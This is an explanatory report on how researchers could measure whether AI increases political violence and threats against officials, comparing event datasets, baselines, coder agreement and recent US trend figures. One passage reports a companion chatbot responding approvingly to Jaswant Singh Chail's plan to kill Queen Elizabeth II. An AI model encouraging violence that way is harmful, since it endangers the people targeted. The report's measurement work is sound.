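# Measuring Whether AI Increases Political Violence and the Harassment of Officials

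## What would it mean for AI to increase political violence and harassment?

Political violence is physical force against people or property for a political purpose or because of the target's public role. Examples include assassinations, arson at a governor's residence and gunshots through a city councilor's window. Threats and harassment are much more common, and reach officials by voicemail, email and social media, and occasionally at the front door. Police forces, universities and advocacy groups count such incidents, mostly for reasons unrelated to artificial intelligence (AI). Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, software that writes text, imitates voices and generates pictures on request has come into everyday use, and researchers and officials have begun to ask whether it increases political violence and harassment.

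In the United States, political violence and harassment have grown alongside AI use. The U.S. Capitol Police, who protect Congress, reported that threat cases rose in 2025 for the third year in a row, according to *To Counter Rising Political Violence, America Needs to Reinforce Its Early Warning*, a Just Security article by a Princeton University team. This is weak evidence that AI caused the increase, because much else happened in American politics in those years. AI's share of the rise, if any, is the difference between the recorded count and the count there would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

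### Violence, threats and harassment

A threat is a communication that expresses an intent to harm a person, whether or not it is a crime. Harassment is hostile conduct toward a person that is neither a threat nor an attack, such as stalking, circulating fake sexual images or videos, or doxing (publishing someone's home address).

Researchers define harassment in slightly different ways. Day, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing the Threats and Harassment Dataset (THD)*, count any deliberate conduct that a reasonable person would find aggressively intimidating or alarming, up to the point of assault, and they include incidents that break no law. Ramachandran, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Intimidation of State and Local Officeholders*, told the state legislators they surveyed that harassment meant persistent, uninvited behavior that causes distress or fear. Following a county clerk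 to her car one evening clearly fits the dataset's definition, but it may not be persistent enough to fit the survey's.

Whether AI has increased political violence depends partly on whether threats count as violence. ACLED, a project that records conflict events around the world, limits "political violence" to the use of force by a group with a political purpose or with distinct political effects. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also includes threats and intimidation, such as those against elected officials or candidates. If AI led to ten thousand extra threatening emails to legislators but no extra assaults, political violence would have increased under Carnegie's definition but not under ACLED's.

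Counting force separately from threats avoids this and keeps rare events visible. Ramachandran and colleagues surveyed local officeholders in 2022 and 2023, and 36 percent reported harassment over the previous three months, 18 percent reported threats and about 1 percent reported a physical attack. A combined total would barely change even if attacks doubled.

Threats and attacks also often come from different people. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) describes a Secret Service study of all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. None of the 43 who attacked had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Fewer than a tenth of the 83 had directly threatened the target or a law enforcement agency, although two-thirds had revealed their thoughts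 in some other way, to relatives or friends or in a diary. The study predates social media and, as Fein and Vossekuil acknowledge, may leave out people whom a quick response to a threat had stopped. Even so, a rise in threats is a poor guide to how many attacks will follow.

Recent counts of harassment and violence have moved in opposite directions. Threats and harassment against local officials became more frequent in 2024 while total political violence declined, according to the Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton. Polizei Berlin's *Politisch motivierte Kriminalität in Berlin 2025* shows a similar split in 2025. Politically motivated offences rose 3.4 percent to 8,645, while the violent offences among them fell 7.6 percent to 902.

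ADL's *Audit of Antisemitic Incidents 2025* lists 6,274 cases of harassment, vandalism and assault in the United States, a third fewer than in 2024, yet physical assaults reached their highest level since the Anti-Defamation League began its count in 1979. Axios' *Assaults against U.S. Jews reach 46-year high* (2026) puts the number of assaults at 203, up from 196 the year before. A difference of seven could easily be chance, but the evidence is stronger that assaults did not fall when harassment fell steeply. Bomb threats against Jewish institutions fell much more sharply, from 996 in 2023 to 627 in 2024 and 59 in 2025. Large changes are unsurprising because one person can send hundreds of threats from a keyboard.

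Sometimes one count falls and another rises because the same people have changed tactics. The Princeton team writes in Just Security that groups such as the Proud Boys shifted in 2025 from physical mobilization to doxing and other online targeting of opponents. Such a shift can change both counts even if nobody has become more or less hostile.

### AI as tool, influence and grievance

AI could affect these counts in three ways. The most familiar is that someone who already means harm uses AI as a tool to write threats, fake a voice or research a target. In 2025 Caitlin Roper, who works for an Australian activist group, received a stream of images and videos depicting her violent death, some showing her in a blue floral dress that she owns. The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, also reports that some of the harassers claimed to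 have used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to research how to find Roper and her colleagues at home.

AI can also influence what people want to do or how far they will go. A chatbot may encourage a user who talks about killing, or a fabricated video of an atrocity may draw a crowd into the streets. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after a companion chatbot had responded approvingly to his plan.

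When AI is a grievance, people are angry at the technology or its industry, for example over data centers or lost jobs. In April 2026, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The Carnegie Endowment names fear of AI as a motive for violence that is not clearly left or right. One theory is that people direct this anger at visible figures like Gibson because no one is clearly accountable for the harm that automated decisions cause.

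The channels leave different evidence. If AI was a tool or an influence, investigators may find chatbot logs on the suspect's phone. The shooting at Gibson's house required no AI, so a tally of "AI-enabled attacks" would probably omit it, although opposition to the AI industry's buildings may be the whole reason it happened. Stricter chatbot safeguards would not prevent such an attack.

### The baseline and the counterfactual

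AI increased the number of incidents if more occurred than would have occurred in the same place and period without AI. Researchers can't observe this counterfactual, so they have to estimate it. Their estimate is the baseline, meaning the level and pattern of incidents to expect if AI had no effect.

People often use "baseline" to mean the usual past level. The Bridging Divides Initiative does so when it describes the about 25 incidents in December 2024 as a return to the high baseline of earlier that year. This is fine as description, but the past level can stand in for the counterfactual only if nothing else important changed.

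Other causes of violence and harassment often change while AI use is growing. ADL recorded an average of eight antisemitic incidents a day from 2020 to 2022 and 17 a day in 2025. Between those two periods, Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, which ADL regards as the turning point. Chatbots also came into general use in those years, so a careless analyst could attribute the doubling to them. The fall in incidents from 2024 to 2025 had separate causes. On college campuses, incidents dropped by 66 percent, which ADL attributes mostly to the decline of the protest encampments.

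Threats and harassment against local officials surge in election years, as the Princeton team points out in Just Security. We should therefore expect more of both in 2026, a midterm year, than in 2025, even if AI has no effect.

### Presence, necessity and increase

The sentence "AI is fueling political violence" can mean that AI was used in an incident, that the incident would not have happened without AI, or that AI increased the total number of incidents in a given place and period. The first claim is the easiest to document. A chat log may show that someone used a chatbot to draft a threat, for example, or telltale flaws may show that a video was made with AI. But such evidence does not show that AI was necessary for the incident or that it increased the total.

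The main reason is substitution. A person who uses AI might have acted anyway by other means. In 2023 a judge in Florida received a video of a figure who looked and walked like her being hacked and shot to death. The Star reports that its maker most likely used the character editor in the video game Grand Theft Auto 5. Someone with the same intent today would probably use an AI video generator. The threat would then be recorded as AI-made, but the number of threats would be the same.

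Not all AI-made threats need be substitutes for threats people would have made anyway, though. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the reporters that software can now replicate a real person from a single profile picture, where it once needed as many photos as only film stars have. Cloning a voice used to take hours of recordings and now takes less than a minute. The Florida video presumably took its maker some patience. Once making such a video no longer does, people who would have given up may go ahead, and people who would have sent one threat may send fifty. How many such people there are is an empirical question that can't be settled from a single case.

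AI may also make each threat worse without changing the number of threats. Roper said that "weird little details", such as the dress, made the images feel more real and like a different kind of violation. A count of incidents would not capture this, so measuring the harm to officials also requires some measure of severity.

AI can also prevent incidents. Platforms use automated moderation to find and remove threatening posts, and similar software can help analysts notice a dangerous person early. ADL reports that its Threat Monitoring Unit, which combines proprietary technology with expert analysis, has identified more than 300 potential threats since 2024, including plans for mass-casualty attacks. Some of the people involved would have done nothing, and the police might have found others without help, so this figure is not a count of prevented attacks. Estimating AI's benefits, like estimating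 its harms, requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

Safeguards inside AI products, such as a chatbot's refusal to write a death threat, can limit the violence and harassment that AI adds, but they can't bring the total below the baseline of a world without chatbots. Alice Marwick of the research organization Data & Society told the Times that most of these guardrails are "more like a lazy traffic cop than a firm barrier". Moderation and threat detection, by contrast, could in principle bring the total below that baseline.

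The quantity of interest is therefore a net effect:

net effect = observed incidents − counterfactual incidents = incidents AI added − incidents AI prevented

In a hypothetical city, officials receive 200 threats in a year, each from a different person. Forty of the senders used a chatbot, and ten of those would not have made a threat without it. Another five used no AI but were angry about a new data center, and would not have made threats without the AI industry's expansion. Automated screening also helped the police prevent 12 threats. AI was therefore used in 40 threats, was necessary for 15, and raised the total by three, from 197 to 200. A newspaper could truthfully report any of those figures. If screening had prevented 20 threats instead of 12, AI would have lowered the total by five, even though 40 threats would still have involved a chatbot.

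AI's net effect has to be calculated separately for violence, threats and harassment. AI might raise threats but lower violence, if making a fake video satisfies some people who would otherwise have gone to an official's house. That is a guess, and it is just as easy to imagine AI raising both, with easy threats serving as a first step toward an attack. A single combined figure would not distinguish these two cases.

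### Why forecasts need a fixed measure and baseline

Predictions like "AI will increase political violence" are common, but nobody can score them because they don't specify a measure. In 2024, for example, threats against local officials rose while total political violence fell, so anyone choosing the measure afterwards could have called such a prediction either a success or a failure.

On October 19, 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question about the United States, *Will there be at least 10 fatalites caused in post-election political violence*, with an answer due by January 23, 2021. Its forecasters' combined estimate was 36 percent, and the answer was no. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. This forecast scores 0.36², or about 0.13, where zero is perfect and a forecast of 50 percent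 always scores 0.25. One result is little evidence of skill, since an event with a 36 percent chance fails to happen nearly two times in three, but scores over many such questions separate good forecasters from bad ones.

A forecast of AI's contribution to threats, as opposed to their total number, needs a baseline that the forecaster writes down before the results are in. The forecast "Threats against local officials will rise in 2026" would be correct even if the midterm elections alone caused the rise. A forecaster could instead publish the count expected with no AI effect, with a range around it, and predict how far the actual count will exceed it. Or the forecaster could name a comparison in advance, such as places with heavy and light use of AI, and predict the difference between them. Forecasting how many threats will contain AI-generated material is simpler, but that number measures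 AI's presence, and it would rise as AI replaced older software even if nobody sent an additional threat.

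## How is an incident turned into data?

Most research on political violence uses event data, in which each row describes one incident. Coders, who may be research assistants or computer programs, fill in the columns from news articles and court records. They follow a codebook, a written set of rules on what to include and how to classify it. Depending on those rules, a week of abuse against one official could become one row, several hundred rows or none. A finding that AI has raised the number of incidents therefore applies only to the kind of incident covered by the codebook used.

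Four systems cover different parts of the problem. Princeton's Threats and Harassment Dataset (THD) records hostile conduct toward local officials. Its founders searched tens of thousands of news sources and added cases from partners such as ADL and the National League of Cities (*Elected officials are being threatened and attacked. We're tracking that*, Good Authority, 2022). ACLED covers demonstrations as well as violence, and its *United States* (2023) gives the rules for American events.

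The Terrorism and Targeted Violence database (T2V), from the University of Maryland research center START, records planned attacks in the United States, including those that failed or were stopped. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* (2026) sets out the database's rules. GDELT uses software, not human coders, to extract events from news text. The GDELT Project's *Data Format Codebook* (2013) describes each record as an action by one actor on another. GDELT monitors news in over 100 languages and updates every 15 minutes, according to Baselight's *Global real-time news event database covering nearly every country worldwide*.

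| | THD | ACLED | T2V | GDELT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One incident of threat or harassment | One interaction between the same actors, in one place, on one day | One attack or plot | One action by one actor upon another |
| Sources | News search and partner organizations | More than 2,800 vetted US sources | News and public court records | News, by machine |
| Threshold | Conduct that a reasonable person would find intimidating, criminal or not | Physical force with a political purpose, or a demonstration of three or more people | A premeditated crime with a target, meant to affect a wider public or publicize a grievance | Any action the software recognizes |
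| Motive | An issue or "unknown" | No column; actor names, tags and notes give clues | Yes/no fields for terrorism and hate crime | No field |
| Updates | Monthly, about a month behind | Weekly | No schedule in the codebook | Every 15 minutes |

### Which reports qualify

Coders first need a pool of reports, and the choice of sources limits what evidence of AI can reach the dataset. A court file may contain a suspect's conversations with a chatbot, while a news story from the morning after an attack rarely does. Adding a source later can create an artificial spike in the data, because it brings in events that coders would previously have missed. To limit such spikes, when ACLED takes on a source that yields many events, it first adds that source's older events to the past data.

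The coder then decides whether a report describes the right kind of incident. Threats are hard to judge because people often wish harm on officials without saying they will cause it. ISD's *Tick tock traitor*, a study of online posts about US public officials, separates explicit threats from veiled ones, and both from "threatening language", which includes telling a politician "I hope you die". It excludes generic toxicity and calls to imprison officials. If all three categories are counted, the total will change with how crudely people talk about politics. Counting only explicit threats makes the total change less for that reason, but misses people who have learned to word their threats carefully.

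THD has a lower threshold, since it includes harassment that breaks no law. ACLED leaves out threats, intimidation and online violence because it records only events that reportedly took place.

T2V falls between the two. START includes a foiled plot only if the perpetrator had identified a possible target and taken at least one step toward the attack, such as acquiring a weapon, watching the target, recruiting others or writing a manifesto. It excludes hoaxes and threats with no such step, even when prosecutors brought charges. Restricting the database to people who had begun to prepare makes sense for a study of attacks, because few attackers send threats first. But T2V can't detect a rise in threats that nobody acts on, and it can miss cases where police arrest the sender before any preparation.

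The rule also changed in less than a year. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* (2025) gave "surveilling or researching a target" as an example of a step. The 2026 version drops researching and adds writing a manifesto. Both lists are only examples, so a coder could still count research, but a man who asked a chatbot for a mayor's address and then threatened her would have qualified more clearly under the 2025 version.

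Another change broadened the definition. The 2025 version required danger to human life, while the 2026 version also covers danger to critical infrastructure. This could include sabotage of an empty data center, if coders classify data centers as critical infrastructure. Analysts can reliably compare years only if START has applied the newer rules to the older events.

Motive can also decide whether an event qualifies. ACLED excludes violence with purely personal or criminal motives, and it illustrates this rule with two mass shootings from the same weekend in August 2019. It would include the one in El Paso, where a white nationalist killed 22 people in a Walmart, but not the one in Dayton, where the motive was uncertain and one of the victims was the shooter's sister. An attack by someone who had lost a job to automation could be included or excluded, depending on whether the coder saw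 a political act or a personal grudge.

### Merging reports and filling in the columns

Several outlets usually report the same incident, so coders have to recognize when reports describe the same one. They also need a rule for when related acts count as one event. ACLED normally records a single event when the same actors meet in the same place on the same day. A week-long protest therefore counts as seven events if reports confirm each day. Five protests on one topic within a few blocks of each other in Atlanta count as one event. ACLED combines them so that its count doesn't depend on whether a reporter writes "demonstrations" or "five demonstrations".

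The merging rule also affects how attacks are counted. In June 2025 a gunman disguised as a police officer drove to the homes of at least four Minnesota officials and opened fire at two of them, killing State Representative Melissa Hortman and her husband (ACLED, *United States and Canada*, 2026). An analyst could count one plot, two shootings or four visits. ACLED's rule would put shootings in different towns in separate rows, while T2V, which focuses on plots, would more naturally use one row. GDELT's software matches codes, so two articles that describe the same attacker differently can produce two rows.

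The date recorded for an incident may not be when it happened or began. If a source gives only the week of an event, ACLED enters the middle of that week and marks the date as less precise. If the source gives only the month, ACLED enters the middle of the month. START dates a plot by when it ended, which for a foiled plot is the day of the first arrest. A plot that began in conversations with a chatbot in 2025 and ended with an arrest in 2026 therefore counts as a 2026 event. As a result, a study that matches incidents to the release of a new AI model could miss a connection or find one that doesn't exist.

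Threats are hard to assign to a single place. An emailed threat can come from one town and target someone in another, and news reports often give only the target's location. Researchers need the sender's location to test whether places with heavy AI use produce more threats.

ACLED's *How Is Violence Against Local Government Officials and Administrators Captured* (2023) describes a "local administrators" tag that identifies the target of an incident. The tag covers attacks on mayors, councilors and other employees of government below the national level, and on local government property, but not attacks on members of Congress.

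Even datasets that use the same labels can define them differently. GDELT Cloud's *Conflict Data* describes a newer product, still in beta, that codes news automatically using ACLED's categories but none of its data. GDELT Cloud defines an "attack" on civilians as lethal violence or a targeted assassination, while ACLED has no minimum number of deaths and includes attempts to inflict harm. A shot through a window that hits nobody clearly fits ACLED's definition but may not fit GDELT Cloud's, so an analyst who joined the two series would see a drop where the definition changed. GDELT Cloud also puts threats and attacks in different event families, which separates "X threatened to bomb Y" from "X bombed Y".

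The original GDELT table gives each action a hostility score from −10 to +10, based only on the type of action. The UK's statistics office, ONS, points out that a protest by 10 people gets the same score as one by 10,000. So the score doesn't help in judging whether AI has made threats more severe.

Motive is the hardest detail to record, because the person who knows it may be unidentified, dead or lying. ACLED relies on the attacker's stated affiliation, a manifesto or known associations. THD's coders can often identify the issue behind an incident, such as an election or a school policy, but the Bridging Divides Initiative's *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2026) lists most of the events reported for March 2026 as having unknown or unclassified motives. If anger at AI were behind some of these incidents, the data would not show it.

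### Revising the data later

Event datasets keep changing after publication, because court cases reveal new facts and old incidents come to light. ACLED releases each week's events on the following Tuesday and corrects them when better information arrives. In the Bridging Divides Initiative's *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2025), the additions are large compared with the monthly count. An update on September 25, 2025 added over 40 events, nearly 20 of them for August, and one the following May added over 30, including 15 for March.

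Roughly half of the new events in each update belonged to months other than the latest. Both updates also reported a fall in incidents in the latest month. Some of that fall may be real, but the latest month always has the least complete count, so it tends to look low beside earlier months, to which coders have already added events. It is fairer to compare the first published figure for every month, or to wait until additions have mostly stopped. Researchers who want to test a forecast later should save a dated copy of the data.

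Evidence of AI use is likely to emerge especially late. Investigators may need months to get a suspect's chat logs, and prosecutors may need longer to present them in court, so data on recent incidents will understate AI's involvement.

### One invented case in four datasets

Suppose a city councilor votes for a data center. Over ten days, one person sends her 300 abusive emails written with a chatbot. The emails insult her and her family but express no intent to harm anyone. One night somebody fires a shot into her house, hurting nobody, and leaves a note that reads "Stop the data center". Police don't know whether the same person sent the emails and fired the shot. (The case is invented, but its ending resembles the shooting at Ron Gibson's home.)

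| System | The 300 emails | The shot and the note |
|---|---|---|
| THD | Probably one harassment event | None, or one threat |
| ACLED | None | One event: "Violence against civilians", "Attack", with the tag "local administrators" |
| T2V | None | One event: terrorism, government target, firearms |
| GDELT | None, unless the press covers them | One or more rows for an assault, depending on the articles |

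THD's definition leaves it unclear how to count the emails. Day and colleagues define harassment as "instances" of intimidating conduct, which could mean the whole campaign or each message, though the campaign is the more natural reading. THD had about 350 events for the first eight months of 2025, so counting each email would nearly double that number because of one person using a chatbot. Researchers could record the campaign as one event and put the number of messages in a separate column. As for the shot, THD's harassment category stops short of assault, but a coder might record the note as a threat, since leaving it beside a bullet hole communicates an intention to do harm.

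ACLED would not record the emails. For the shot, the coder would also have to label the attacker. ACLED (2023) uses "Sole Perpetrator (United States)" for someone who carries out a politically motivated attack alone, and "Unidentified Armed Group" for unknown people suspected of belonging to an armed group. If the house was empty, the coder might classify the shot as "Looting/property destruction" instead. That would move the case out of political violence and into "Strategic developments", a category that ACLED warns against comparing across places and periods.

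In T2V, the note makes the case clear. START requires signs that the perpetrator wanted to intimidate a wider population or publicize a grievance, and a bullet without a note might show neither. The coder would also have to guess at intent. START counts an assassination as successful only when the target dies, so the attack failed if the shooter meant to kill the councilor but succeeded if the aim was to frighten her. The summary might mention the emails, but only if the police connect them to the shooter.

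GDELT's result depends on press coverage. If the councilor kept the emails to herself, GDELT would have no row for them. If newspapers mentioned them after the shooting, the software might code them as an act of threatening or criticizing and assign the wrong date.

In the *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)* (2025), from the research organization CNA, each row is instead a person. The database covers offenders aged 18 or over whose attacks took place between 2001 and 2020. Under rules like these, the invented case would produce no row until police identified the shooter, and none at all if the shooter was 17.

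An analyst should not add the four counts together, because three of them could include the same shot. AI's effect may also appear in one dataset and not another. In this case, AI was a tool in the emails and possibly a grievance behind the shooting. THD is most likely to record the emails, while ACLED and T2V would record only the shooting.

### Do two coders agree?

If two people apply the same codebook to the same reports and often disagree, the rules are too vague or the reports too thin. Simple percentage agreement is misleading for rare events, because coders who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

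κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, given how often each coder answers "yes".

Suppose two coders mark whether AI played a part in each of 100 incidents. Both answer "yes" for four and "no" for 90. Only the first answers "yes" for another four, and only the second for the remaining two. They agree on 94 of the 100, but most of that agreement could arise by chance. The first coder answered "yes" 8 percent of the time and the second 6 percent. By chance they would both answer "yes" in 0.08 × 0.06, or 0.5 percent of cases, and both answer "no" in 0.92 × 0.94, or 86.5 percent, so the expected agreement is 87 percent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54.

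That is mediocre because the coders agreed on only four of the ten incidents in which at least one of them saw AI. One coder would report eight incidents involving AI and the other six. If the question had been whether the target was a woman, and each coder had answered "yes" for about half the incidents, the same 94 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

Two coders can agree perfectly and both be wrong, for example if both assume that fluent English means a chatbot wrote the threat. Still, low agreement is a warning that differences between years may come from who did the coding. ACLED reviews its data internally in several stages, which should catch many mistakes, but neither its codebook nor START's gives an agreement statistic.

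### Language models as coders

A language model can use a codebook to fill in the columns from a news article in seconds. Researchers can then code far more reports than a university team could read, or recode ten years of them when a rule changes.

Early tests of using language models to label text were encouraging. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT label tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing, without giving it examples. Judged against trained research assistants' labels, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than paid crowd workers, and each label cost less than a third of a cent. However, crowd workers are a low standard of comparison, and the tasks were simpler than deciding why somebody shot at a house.

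A model can label most items correctly and still produce false findings. Baumann, Röttger, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 different models, then used the labels to test more than 2,000 hypotheses. They reached the wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three with the best models, and for about half with small models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but measuring trends depends on whether the mistakes stay the same from year to year. Public collections of labeled threats also use inconsistent definitions of a threat, so a model's measured accuracy depends partly on whose labels the tester trusts.

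Switching coders partway through a series can create a false trend, even when the new coder is better. For example, 100 of every 1,000 monthly reports might describe real threats. If human coders find 70 of those and wrongly include 1 percent of the other 900 reports, they record 79 threats. If a language model then replaces them, finds 90 of the real threats and wrongly includes 3 percent of the other reports, it records 117. Recorded threats rise by 48 percent, though the number of real threats is the same.

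This is especially troublesome for studies of AI because research teams are likely to adopt language models in the same years as the public does. The break in the series will therefore come at about the same time as any effect of AI on threats, and a statistical test can't separate the two using that series alone.

The surest way to fix a break in the series is to recode all of it with the new tool. If that costs too much, a team can have both the old and new coders code the same year of reports and publish the difference for each type of incident. It should also record exactly which model and instructions it used. Companies replace and retire their models, so a team that depends on one may be forced into another break. The team can avoid this by using a model it can download and keep. GDELT Cloud's users should expect such breaks, because GDELT Cloud has announced that its classification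 accuracy and field definitions will change while the product is in beta.

### Fields for AI involvement

None of the four systems has a published field for AI. START's codebook of October 2026 defines 62 variables, including 19 for the target and 14 for the weapon. None covers the use of AI or anger at AI, and only the terrorism and hate crime fields cover ideology. ACLED's *Tags in the Data* lists tags as specific as "statue" and "count every vote", but none for AI or data centers. *Gdelt Dataset* shows that GDELT's event table has 61 columns, which cover actors, actions, places and press attention, but not AI or motive. Published descriptions of THD mention targets, tactics and issues, but no AI field.

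Analysts can instead search the free text in T2V's summaries or ACLED's notes. ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) reports both the Gibson shooting and a count of demonstrations against data centers, so the information exists even without a tag. But coders mention a chatbot only if a source did and they thought it worth including. When the text doesn't mention AI, a reader can't tell whether investigators ruled it out or never checked.

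Three extra fields would fix much of this.

| Field | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Role of AI | Tool; influence; grievance; none found; not examined |
| Strength of evidence | Documented; indirect; claim only |
| Who asserted it | Perpetrator; target; police or prosecutor; court; company; journalist; coder |

The role field should allow several answers, since someone who hates AI companies may still use a chatbot to find an executive's address. The default should be "not examined", and "none found" should mean that someone with access to the evidence looked. The coder should also briefly note what each grievance is about, because people oppose data centers over water, electricity and land as well as AI, and "Stop the data center" doesn't show which.

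"Documented" evidence would include chat logs, files from a suspect's device and a company's account records. "Indirect" evidence would include visual flaws in a video, a suspiciously uniform writing style or a result from detection software. "Claim only" would cover an official's statement that a message sounded like ChatGPT, and the harassers' claim that they used Grok to look for Caitlin Roper. Perpetrators may boast and officials may guess, so the identity of the source is as important as the claim.

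In the invented case, a coder would record the emails as "tool, claim only, target" if the councilor merely suspected that a chatbot was used. The coder would change this to "tool, documented, police" once detectives obtained the sender's account records. The shooting would be "grievance, documented, perpetrator", with "data center" as the subject, because the note is physical evidence of a stated motive. That motive may not be sincere, so the coder should change the entry if the note turns out to have been written to mislead.

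These fields record only whether AI was present, but they would give researchers a consistent set of cases to study if coders also applied them to earlier years. Otherwise, a field introduced in 2027 would show AI cases jumping from zero that year. When ACLED approves a new tag, it already corrects its past data so that the tag applies consistently to a set region or period. For AI, coders would ideally go back to before ChatGPT's release and double-code a sample from each year to check that agreement between coders, measured by kappa, doesn't drift.

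## How much violence and harassment is there to begin with?

The main datasets don't record whether AI was involved, so researchers have to look for its effect as a rise in total incidents above the number they would otherwise expect. Most American counts of attacks and threats rose in 2025, some steeply. In surveys, local officials report experiencing high but fairly steady levels of hostility. Several of these series cover almost no time before ChatGPT was released.

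### Attacks and plots

ACLED's *Deadly attacks on local officials reflect the rise of the lone gunman* (2026) describes violence against local officials in the United States and Canada as rare in 2025, as in earlier years. It singles out two American cases: the Minnesota shootings, whose gunman had a list of 45 elected officials, and an arson two months earlier at the residence of Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. Melissa Hortman, who was killed in the Minnesota shootings, was the first state legislator assassinated in the country in ten years. With about one such killing a decade, it would take a long time to detect a doubling of the true rate.

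T2V, the University of Maryland database, has larger numbers because it covers every kind of target and includes failed and foiled plots. START's *August News* reports 235 terrorism events in 2024 and 332 in 2025, a 41 percent increase. Events aimed at government personnel or buildings rose from 50 to 125, which accounted for 75 of the 97 additional events.

Any explanation of the rise therefore has to account for why attackers turned on government in particular. One obvious candidate is the conflict over federal immigration operations, which the Princeton team writing in Just Security says worsened the risk of violence that year. The general spread of chatbots is a less obvious candidate, though it could have helped people who were already angry at the government.

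Deaths in the terrorism events in T2V rose from 10 to 42, and injuries rose from 93 to 205. These are the least stable of START's figures because one attack on a crowd can kill a dozen people.

The whole database is much bigger. *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (Kane, 2026) counts 2,976 events from 2023 to 2025, but that total includes hate crimes, school and workplace violence, and mass attacks over personal grievances. It is too high to use as a count of political violence because it includes school shootings with no political purpose.

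The American rise in attacks does not appear in the global figures. ACLED's *Violence Targeting Local Officials* (2026) counts 2,653 incidents worldwide in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024. The five-year total is at least 13,900, or about 2,780 a year, so 2025 was a little below average. Berlin police also recorded fewer violent political offences in 2025. Chatbots spread in most of the world at about the same time, so if they strongly increased attacks everywhere, the global count should have risen. But cartels and insurgents commit much of the violence it covers, and a change in one of their conflicts could easily hide a modest effect of AI.

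The starting year matters too. American political violence is rising again after fluctuating since its heights in 2020 and 2021, according to Princeton University's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2026), so a comparison that begins in 2022 or 2023 starts from a relatively calm period. *The Return of Political Violence* (Kalmoe, 2026) finds that today's levels are far below those of America's worst eras, although the trend resembles the way those eras began.

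The Carnegie Endowment's *Political Violence in the U.S* (2026) reports that political violence has persisted while nonpolitical homicides have fallen for several years. A general increase in violence therefore does not explain why political violence remains high, and the cause seems to be specific to politics.

### Threats to national officials

The best-known counts come from the U.S. Capitol Police. Their Threat Assessment Section opens a case when it investigates a concerning statement, behavior or communication directed at members of Congress, their families, their staff or the Capitol buildings. A case can therefore involve harassment without a threat. The agency's *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2024* (2025) and *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025* (2026) together give nine years of counts.

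| Year | Cases | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3,939 | |
| 2018 | 5,206 | +1,267 |
| 2019 | 6,955 | +1,749 |
| 2020 | 8,613 | +1,658 |
| 2021 | 9,625 | +1,012 |
| 2022 | 7,501 | −2,124 |
| 2023 | 8,008 | +507 |
| 2024 | 9,474 | +1,466 |
| 2025 | 14,938 | +5,464 |

Cases more than doubled between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They fell by 22 percent in 2022 and stayed below the 2021 peak until 2025, when they exceeded it by a wide margin. The police also widened their intake in 2025, which may explain part of the jump.

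Federal charges for threatening public officials began rising at about the same time as the Capitol Police cases. Known charges averaged 38 a year from 2013 to 2016 and 62 a year from 2017 to 2022. They cover threats to police officers, teachers and health officials as well as politicians, yet the Capitol Police alone averaged nearly 7,000 cases a year in the later period. Most threatening conduct never leads to a federal charge, so counting charges would be a slow and insensitive way to detect an effect of AI.

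The Princeton team in Just Security cites more than 560 threats against federal judges in the 2025 fiscal year, up 10 percent. The U.S. Marshals Service, which protects the judges, recorded another 275 from October 2025 to mid-April 2026. At that pace, the 2026 fiscal year would end with about 510, a decline.

The Supreme Court reports a steeper rise. Northeastern Global News' *Are public officials facing greater danger today than before?* reports testimony by Justice Elena Kagan that violent threats rose 28 percent in 2025, and that the court's police expect a further 38 percent increase in 2026. Kagan was asking Congress for more security money at the time, and the 2026 figure is a forecast by an agency that would benefit from a high number. Her request is no reason to doubt the 2025 figure.

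The Secret Service had handled about 10,000 threat-related cases in 2026 by late July, according to ABC News' *Off the charts* (2026). *U.S. Secret Service official* (Mangan, 2026, for CNBC) reports that this was 40 percent more than in the same period of 2025, which implies roughly 7,100 cases then. The Secret Service's figure includes threats to Supreme Court justices, so adding it to the court's own count would count some threats twice.

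### Violent posts about officials

ISD's study of online posts measures public hostility, most of which never reaches the police. ISD searched X, Reddit, BlueSky, YouTube and online forums for posts that named any of 26 prominent officials near violent words. It then used OpenAI's language models to look for violent rhetoric in a random sample of 800,000 posts, one in 20 of the total, and found about 8,500 posts that contained it. The number of such posts rose 241 percent between the year ending in September 2022 and the year ending in September 2025.

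To check whether the platforms had simply grown, the researchers also tracked posts about unrelated subjects such as puppies and pizza, and those rose only 6 percent. Posts that mentioned the officials near violent words, threatening or not, rose 179 percent. If violent posts grew to 3.41 times their earlier number and all such mentions to 2.79 times, the violent share of mentions grew by about 22 percent (3.41 / 2.79 = 1.22). Most of the increase in violent posts therefore accompanied a surge in heated discussion of these officials, and a smaller part came from that discussion turning more violent.

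The choice of officials probably exaggerates the trend. ISD picked people who had received credible threats during the study period, which favors those who became prominent late in it. For example, Zohran Mamdani is on the list, but few people outside New York had heard of him in 2021. A list made in 2021 would probably have shown a smaller rise.

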